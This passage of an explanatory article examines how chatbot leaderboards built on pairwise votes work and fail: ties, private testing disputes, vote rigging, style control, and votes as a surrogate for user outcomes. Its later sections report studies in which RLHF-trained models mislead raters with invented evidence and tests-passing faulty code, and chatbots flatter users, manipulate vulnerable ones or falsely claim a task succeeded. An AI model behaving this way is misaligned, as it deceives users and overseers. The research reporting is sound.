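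Arena's votes compare only two answers, so they can't be used to test what happens when a third is added. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to choose between two or three answers, and collected 138,400 judgements. Adding a near-copy of one answer took choices mostly from that answer, as in the bus example. Compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength, it raised the odds of the models choosing the other original answer over the copied one by about 10%. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was much smaller, and only two of the four models showed it clearly. The evidence that people break the axiom in this setting is weaker still, because in an older set of human ratings the shift was clear for only one pair, two versions of Claude.

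### Ties and repeated votes

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so analysts must decide how to handle them. In the earlier example, with 42 votes for reply A, 18 for reply B and 40 ties, dropping the ties gives A a lead of 147 points. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Chatbot Arena does, reduces the lead to 85 points. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson published an extended model that treats a tie as a third outcome. This model also gives A a 147-point lead, and it uses a separate parameter to measure how common ties are.

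The choice of how to count ties matters most when the two models are nearly the same. In the older Arena data, 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. This is why the multipliers in the table fall when ties count as half wins.

Votes for "both are bad" need a rule too. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which has people compare browser games that AI systems built, counts such a vote as half a win for each system, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves these votes out. Under either rule, the scores don't show how often people disliked both options.

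Treating repeated votes by one person as independent makes intervals too narrow. The 70-point margin in the worked example assumes 100 independent judgements. If ten people each voted ten times, and each person picked the same chatbot every time, there would be only ten independent judgements and the margin would be about 220 points. Most people are less consistent, so the right margin would lie between the two. An analyst can estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of people, with all their votes, and refitting the scores each time.

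This correction requires knowing who cast each vote. The Arena dataset in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does not identify voters, so outsiders cannot use it to make the correction. The site's early figures of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users average fewer than three votes per user, but a small group could still have voted far more often.

### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena concerns who gets to enter models and how often. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience with submissions.

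"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under codenames and could choose which to publish. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the same period. The researchers found none from academic labs. Publishing only the best of many versions inflates its score, because the top-scoring version has probably been lucky as well.

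The size of that inflation is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures. In their summary, they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in the main text they reported about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this would fade as new votes came in.

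A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much luck raises the score of the best of many versions. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would come out about 14 points too high on average. Fresh votes remove that luck. But the versions that companies test are not identical, so a company that picks the one Arena's voters like most out of 27 keeps an advantage even after fresh votes. LMArena counts this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, which is fair if the voters' favourite is also the best model for users.

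To test the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena is right about the noise, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still gain four places from it.

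The researchers also objected to unequal sampling. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena said that it shows leading models more often to give visitors a better experience. Weighting can correct the scores for unequal sampling, but companies whose models appear more often still collect more prompts. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

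LMArena objected that the paper gave the share of open models as 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of the gap comes from how "open" is defined. The paper estimates 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%.

More data from Arena could help a company train a model to win votes. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, and raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't directly show a gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings of existing models closely match Arena's, but that match might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

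Finally, they complained that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47. This can undermine the scores by breaking links in the network and leaving old models with votes on old prompts. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It agreed to mark retired models more clearly.

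### Careless and dishonest votes

A leaderboard's rankings depend on its voters, even when the rules for developers are fair. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and recalculated the rankings. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was.

Random votes shouldn't favour any model, so they should shrink the gaps between scores but leave the order the same on average. If 10% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and a 70-point gap shrinks to about 63 points. The five-place moves more likely happened because many models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores, so a little noise could reorder them. The experiment shows that those ranks were fragile, but three models are too few to estimate how far a typical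 one would move.

First place can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest number whose removal would change the leader, and found that it was two. The search picked the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, and a reader could have treated them as tied without losing anything.

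Deliberate manipulation is more worrying because all the false votes push in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues showed that a developer could usually recognise its own model's answers from the text and then vote for them. They also got an automated script past the site's bot checks and submitted 100 votes, making them all ties to avoid distorting the results. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that, without defences, about a thousand votes could change a model's position in an offline copy of the leaderboard. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on measures that made such an attack considerably more expensive.

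An attacker can improve a model's rank by rigging votes between other models, for instance to pull down a close rival, because all the scores are connected. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that any one model took part in only about 1% of new comparisons, so this method saves the attacker from waiting for the right model to appear. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of votes rigged this way were enough to improve a model's rank.

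Sites can look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's, but honest voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions for qualities such as reasoning and style, and found very low agreement among them. A filter that removed voters who often disagreed with the majority would also remove some careful ones.

Combining many votes cancels out much of this disagreement. Chou and colleagues had four doctoral students act as expert judges of 516 comparisons from the image leaderboard. On a subset of 100, users and experts agreed 72% of the time when neither called a tie. Yet scores calculated from the experts' judgements correlated at 0.88 with scores from users' votes. An Arena score can therefore be a reasonable summary of preference even though many individual votes are debatable.

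### What Arena has changed

Arena has since fixed some of these problems. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena improved its weighting of votes in July 2025 and tightened its filters for repeated prompts and for attempts to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also released the code that calculates the rankings.

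Developers can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues recommended a fixed limit on versions and compulsory publication of every score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current policy, which includes neither. If a model was tested anonymously, the leaderboard marks its score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after its release. This goes further than LMArena's original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten versions in parallel. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that gives the public early access through the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

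Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena found that these votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. Some of its leaderboards adjust for the length and formatting of answers in a similar way.

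Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to correct the agent. In October, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. These measures come closer to the user's interests than votes do, but they cover only what happens during a session. Arena's AutoEvals, launched in July, rank models using reward models trained on past votes, so they predict preference and don't test it against any other measure.

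### More votes, the same question

If 60% of raters prefer the reply that takes the woman's side, 100,000 independent votes would estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points and the score gap to within about 2 points. More votes would not reduce the uncertainty about the effect on the sisters' relationship. Adjusting for risk, as some rankings of medical answers do, requires separate judgements about harm.

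## Finding out what wins votes, and what training on them does

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that takes the woman's side. They may prefer it because it agrees with her, or because it is longer, as it includes a message for her to send. One comparison can't separate these reasons, but thousands can to some extent, because some agreeable replies will be short and some long ones will disagree.

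### How to audit votes

Analysts usually extend the Bradley–Terry regression. Next to the columns for the chatbots, they add a column for each feature that might sway a voter:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *γ* is the weight that best fits the votes. A program can count words, headings and bold phrases. For correctness, somebody has to check both answers and enter 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Agreement is scored the same way, after a reader or a language model judges whether each answer endorses the user's view.

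Suppose the fit gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and agreement a weight of 0.2. If two chatbots are equally strong and their answers are otherwise alike, a correct answer would beat a wrong one 62% of the time, and an answer that agrees with the user would beat one that doesn't 55% of the time. If the correct answer contradicts the user and the wrong one agrees, the correct answer would win only 57% of the time. These voters usually prefer the correct answer, but a chatbot could still gain votes by agreeing more.

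Word counts and heading counts are on different scales, so analysts usually divide each difference by its standard deviation. With a weight of 0.25, each standard deviation of difference then multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.25, or about 1.28.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, audited about 137,000 votes comparing 116 models on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. When they ignored which model wrote each answer, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29% higher odds of winning. When they gave each model its own strength score, the figure fell to 11%. Much of the apparent reward for bold text came from differences between models, since models that use more of it also tend to win more often.

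Long answers also tend to contain more lists and headings, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate in the regression. When the regression included only formatting, bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning, nearly twice the figure after the team added length and language. The other stable result was for varied vocabulary, which was associated with 17% higher odds. Neither result proves that voters like bold text or varied words for their own sake, because a model that interprets the question more accurately may also use more precise terms and emphasise the right ones.

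Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message and 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people who read more pay less attention to formatting, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied this method to the site in *Does style matter?* (2024) and called it style control. The group added four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then standardised the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than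 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of the rating system.

Huang and colleagues used the same formula in two small blind arenas of their own, where people compared models that AI agents had trained. The table gives the weights from all three sets of votes.

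| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Length had the largest weight in predicting votes on Chatbot Arena, while lists had the largest weight in RSI Arena's first round. By RSI Arena's second round, bold phrases no longer had any weight. Those two rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 usable votes, so the weights are imprecise. Even so, an evaluator should estimate the weights from the votes being analyzed rather than borrow them from another site.

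An adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting. The adjustment removes the average reward for the features in the regression, but not for features that nobody measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to label tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but with length and formatting in the regression, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.03, against 0.24 for length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to make fun of them.

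Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of good reasoning, so adjusting for length may also remove some of the credit for the reasoning.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings match capability more closely. Across the 38 models that appeared in both, their unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven capability measures they checked, but chance could explain each drop. They recommend publishing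 both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

To find out whether bold text itself wins votes, an evaluator would have to show some raters an answer with bold text and others the same answer without it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

### Correctness and agreement with the user

None of these adjustments measures whether an answer is right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a language model to help write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

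*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined why raters miss such errors. Crowdworkers gave single responses approval ratings for overall quality, and other crowdworkers marked the responses for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers then prompted models to sound more or less assertive and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with more careful marks from experts. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the response sounded more assertive.

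If the raters who vote also supply the correctness labels for an audit of pairwise votes, they may vote for a confident wrong answer and label it correct. The regression will then overstate how much voters value accuracy. Someone else has to check the facts, preferably without seeing the votes.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether pairwise votes favor responses that agree with the user. They took about 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train chatbots, and had GPT-4 label the responses on 23 features, including truthfulness and authority. A regression on these labels correctly predicted about 71% of the votes not used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. In a separate test with common misconceptions, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a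 well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so newer data is needed to show whether people still reward agreement when they compare much stronger chatbots.

### What Prolific found in 2026

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* updates the HUMAINE study with data up to June 2026, covering 51 models and 23,707 people. For most of the analysis, a language model scored the conversations on features such as flattery, verbosity and whether the chatbot achieved the user's goal. Prolific drew three conclusions that need some explanation.

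Votes are hard to predict. Using everything it could extract from the conversations, Prolific predicted the winner in about 66% of votes that named one, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read both conversations and chose a winner did only about one percentage point better. Prolific calls this a wall and points out that a single factor also explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, but the two percentages measure different things, so their similarity is not evidence of a limit. The remaining votes may depend on things the scores don't measure, such as whether advice fitted the person's circumstances, or people may vote inconsistently. Prolific says it would need to show the same people the same comparisons twice to find out.

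The second conclusion is that "substance beats surface" by about 2.5 to 1. Prolific counted a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and a "cheap win" when the winner was less effective and more verbose or flattering. There were 2.49 times as many taste wins as cheap wins, which doesn't mean that voters gave substance 2.5 times as much weight. Prolific puts the gap between the two at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025. At 2.5 to 1, that would mean about 17% taste wins and 7% cheap wins, so most votes were probably in neither category. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about 6 points.

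"Substance" also means a language model's judgment, based only on the conversation, of whether the chatbot achieved the goal. If the woman asked for an angry message and the chatbot wrote it well, the reply could score highly no matter how her sister reacted.

The regression gives a better idea of the relative weights. When it included a strength score for each model, one standard deviation more goal achievement multiplied the odds of winning by 1.28, and one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied them by 1.12. At those rates, an answer that was two standard deviations higher in sycophancy would nearly make up for being one standard deviation lower in goal achievement.

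The third conclusion is that pooling votes across models more than doubles the apparent reward for sycophancy. When Prolific didn't account for the models' strengths, one standard deviation more sycophancy was associated with 33% higher odds of winning, compared with 12% when it did. For the pooled figure to be larger, the more sycophantic models must also have won more for other reasons. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but if weak models were more sycophantic, sycophancy would go with losing more often, and leaving out the models' strengths would make its reward look smaller.

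Prolific warns that a reward model trained on pooled votes would learn the inflated reward. It might, because a reward model's input includes the text but not the name of the model that wrote it. But the text also shows how good the response is, and Prolific did not train a reward model to check. The 12% is the safer estimate of how much voters rewarded flattery in itself, though it depends on what a language model classified as flattery.

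In Prolific's data, answers with better-calibrated confidence did slightly worse than more certain ones, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found about assertiveness. More verbose answers also did slightly worse, with odds multiplied by 0.96, whereas in RSI Arena's first round the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. This difference may be due to measurement, because Huang and colleagues counted length directly, while Prolific's verbosity scores may have reflected padding. RSI Arena also included some models whose answers were so short that more detail would almost certainly have helped.

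### Advice from chatbots and from Reddit

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a task closer to the woman's problem. It used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment and a reply from each model, without knowing the sources. The raters, whom the paper calls experts, had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching and human resources. Only the 161 people in the first study compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. The often-quoted total of 210 includes people from a second study.

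Each rater scored the four replies separately on six statements, then ranked them from best to worst, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairs. Both models beat the Reddit comments. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, but this refers to the separate scores, where GPT-4o's lead was slight. In the rankings, the two models were practically tied for best overall. GPT-4o did somewhat better when raters considered which advice would help most over several months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

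The study is therefore weak evidence that raters prefer a more sycophantic model, but it does show that their preferences depend on the question they are asked. In the second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the advice. Human comments that a language model had improved came first for overall effectiveness, while improved GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. The model had also expanded the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317. Comments edited with the raters' earlier feedback averaged only 120 words and came last on both questions. Length could account for much of the gap between these two sets of comments, and the researchers did not match the versions for length. No one followed the advice, so even the answers about long-term benefit were predictions.

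### Training a chatbot to win approval

An audit shows what voters reward in the answers chatbots already give, but training on their votes changes those answers. A small preference for confident or agreeable replies may do little harm when it decides a few close votes. Training on that preference, however, can make replies more confident or agreeable in every conversation. The next section formally describes what happens when developers optimise a surrogate.

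*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Ouyang and colleagues used. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. They approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but it was no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for programming. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read.

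These judgements were approval ratings of single answers under time pressure. A side-by-side comparison might have exposed some of the errors, because a correct answer next to a wrong one gives the rater a reason to check. The comparison would help less if both answers came from a model that had learned to sound convincing.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on approval ratings from users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-style conversations, advice and help with bookings. Some chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour when the user would reward it, or to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving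 normally with everyone else.

A test on average users would probably miss this. The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both sometimes worked, but sometimes the chatbot still manipulated users in subtler ways. Simulated users may reward manipulation more readily than real people do, so the study shows what feedback training can produce but not how common it is.

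### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case with real users. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to this, since users can favour more agreeable answers. Memory may also have made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

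OpenAI's release checks did not catch the model's sycophancy. Results from the automated tests and the user trial both looked good, and none of the checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers were worried about the model's tone and style but did not specifically report sycophancy, so the company had only a vague concern to weigh against the favourable results.

The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst behaviour, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its two posts it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user tests look good. It also planned an optional pre-release trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would give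 more weight to testers' hands-on impressions.

OpenAI later began training against sycophancy as well as testing for it. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Prolific's data give some outside support. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had some of the least sycophantic winning answers, and across all companies newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. People's votes still slightly favor flattery, so developers have to keep correcting for it.

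### Training on arena votes

Developers also tune models to win pairwise votes. In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the rankings for style and tone, the customised model was among those that dropped.

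Huang and colleagues ran a more open test in autumn 2026. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model from NVIDIA into a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots in a blind arena. Each agent then received the conversations and votes for its own chatbot (between 213 and 276 of them) and had three more days to improve it. A second arena compared the new versions. Both arenas included NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, as a fixed baseline.

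Eight of the ten chatbots came closer to NVIDIA's in the style-controlled scores. The median gain across all ten was a small one of 28 points, equivalent to going from a 50% win rate to 54%. Benchmark results barely changed, and the chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. The gains can't all be attributed to the votes, because the agents could also use other data and none of them got three extra days without the votes for comparison.

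The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. It had come last in the first round with a median answer of 61 tokens, and the new version's median was 508. It rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's chatbot even after the adjustment for length, presumably because many of the original answers had been too short to be useful. Another chatbot gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its answers by about 40% and stayed level with NVIDIA's.

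The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters. Its score also rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests (higher is worse). The agents' original instructions had not mentioned safety.

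## When a preference can stand in for a later outcome

A surrogate is a quick measure that researchers use in place of a slower outcome they care about. A developer who releases the chatbot with more votes, expecting it to help people more, is using pairwise preference as a surrogate. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and patients have sometimes died as a result.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 2,309 patients one of three such drugs, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats had subsided to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over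 an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, in all these patients before the comparison began, yet they more than doubled the death rate.

### What a surrogate has to do

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out a strict definition. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome. In addition, once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. In simplified notation:

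P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Prentice also excluded the unlikely case in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk the same.

The equation fails if a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs evidently did. A strong correlation between extra heartbeats and death could not rule that out. The equation can hold for some treatments and fail for others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, votes might be a good surrogate for user outcomes when two chatbots differ only in how clearly they explain things, but a bad one when they differ in how much they flatter.

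Prentice's condition requires a surrogate value for each person under one treatment, such as an approval rating. If the condition holds, then among women who give their chatbot's reply 8 out of 10, how well they get on with their sisters a month later should not depend on which chatbot they used. A pairwise vote doesn't provide such a value because the voter has seen both replies. For votes, it is more useful to ask whether *p*, the share of raters who prefer A, predicts Δ, the difference in outcomes, across many pairs of responses.

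Cancer researchers also study when an early measure, or surrogate, can stand in for a later outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surrogates that predict how a patient will do from surrogates that predict how well a treatment works. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who took drugs before surgery, those with no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation had less than half the others' rate of recurrence, progression or death. Yet a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in trials of drugs taken after surgery for one type of breast cancer, where effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

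Such a discrepancy can arise because patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they receive. Similarly, women with minor quarrels may like any reply they get and make up with their sisters anyway. Their ratings would then correlate with their outcomes even if none of the chatbots' replies helped.

### A model with two components

A small model shows how a preference can be informative and still be dangerous to train on. Suppose each response has two qualities. Substance makes it both more popular and more useful. Appeal, such as flattery or false confidence, wins votes but does some harm:

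preference = substance + appeal

outcome = substance − ½ × appeal

Suppose also that substance and appeal are independent and each has a variance of 1. The covariance between preference and outcome is then 1 − ½ = 0.5. The variance of preference is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of the outcome is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. The correlation is 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32.

Preference is a weak guide to outcomes, but it is useful for choosing among existing responses. If substance and appeal are normally distributed, the preferred of two responses has the better outcome about 60% of the time. A response one unit above average on preference is, on average, half a unit above average on substance and half a unit above average on appeal, so its outcome is a quarter of a unit better than average.

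But if training raises appeal by one unit and doesn't change substance, preference rises by one unit and the outcome falls by half a unit. Raising substance by one unit instead would raise both preference and the outcome by one. Since the two changes raise preference equally, training will tend to produce whichever is easier. Users end up worse off whenever appeal rises by more than twice as much as substance. For example, if substance rises by 1 and appeal by 3, preference rises by 4 and the outcome falls by ½.

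The correlation between preference and outcome may not hold after developers train on votes. Suppose they all do, and some increase appeal so much more than others that the standard deviation of appeal doubles. Its variance rises to 4, while the variance of substance stays at 1. The covariance between preference and outcome becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the correlation becomes about −0.32. Votes used to favour the more helpful response 60% of the time, but now they favour the less helpful one 60% of the time.

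*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true goal in the behaviour of some starting system. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the starting system. In one of the paper's examples, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a system trained to maximise average speed did worse than typical human drivers. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose training a system to do well under the worst of all the proxies that have a given correlation with the true goal. This improved worst-case results in several simulated environments. To use the method for chatbots, however, a developer would first have to measure outcomes to estimate the correlation.

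Correlations also weaken when circumstances change for other reasons. Buyse and colleagues describe trials in advanced colorectal cancer in which effects on survival without disease progression explained 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival. In a later set of trials, the figure was 46%, probably because more treatments were available by then to patients whose cancer had progressed. Similarly, a correlation between votes and user outcomes in 2024 might not hold for the chatbots of 2026.

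The harm from appeal is an assumption in the model. If appeal had no effect on outcomes, the correlation would be 0.71, and training that raised appeal would waste effort without hurting anyone. Some appealing features probably help, since people can find what they need faster in a well-formatted answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with their ratings of responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't cover, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it did cover. People therefore seem to reward features they don't name as priorities, but the study doesn't show that these features harm them.

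### Five reasons for a gap

A user's preference may not match the later outcome because the user votes before seeing the result. Suppose a man asks how to get rid of a damp patch on his bedroom wall. One reply recommends a special paint, and the other tells him to check the gutter outside. He prefers the first reply because painting is less trouble, but the patch comes back in November. An evaluator could have learned that the paint had failed by asking him again in the winter.

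Waiting doesn't help if the voter can't check the answer. Suppose the man also asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back while he is on blood pressure tablets. One reply says yes, and the other warns that ibuprofen can interfere with some of these tablets and suggests asking a pharmacist. If he follows the first reply and his blood pressure slowly rises over a year, he may never connect the rise to the ibuprofen. A pharmacist reading both replies could have told him straight away which was better.

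People may also want something now that they would not endorse later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been right.

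Their model describes someone scrolling through posts. An impulsive self keeps scrolling whenever a post is tempting, and a reflective self can decide whether to stop only when a post isn't tempting. Suppose a user wants to read five posts on average. Each post is worth 1.5 to her until she has had enough and nothing after that, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1. She gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from the visit. Suppose the platform then makes its posts more tempting but no better, so that each one has a 50% chance of keeping her there after she has had enough. She now reads six posts on average instead of five, and her gain falls by 1, to 1.5.

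If the platform had instead made its posts interesting for longer, so that she wanted to read six, she would have gained 3. The platform would record a visit of six posts in both cases. If the posts become still more tempting, her visits get longer. At 7.5 posts a visit is worth nothing to her, and beyond that she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even if the platform had no interest in profit.

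Raters who stop to compare two replies choose more deliberately than people who are scrolling, but their votes can have the same weakness. A student who wants to learn programming may prefer the reply that fixes her code to the one that gives her a hint, then regret it in the exam. Someone who only needs working code would make the same choice without regretting it later.

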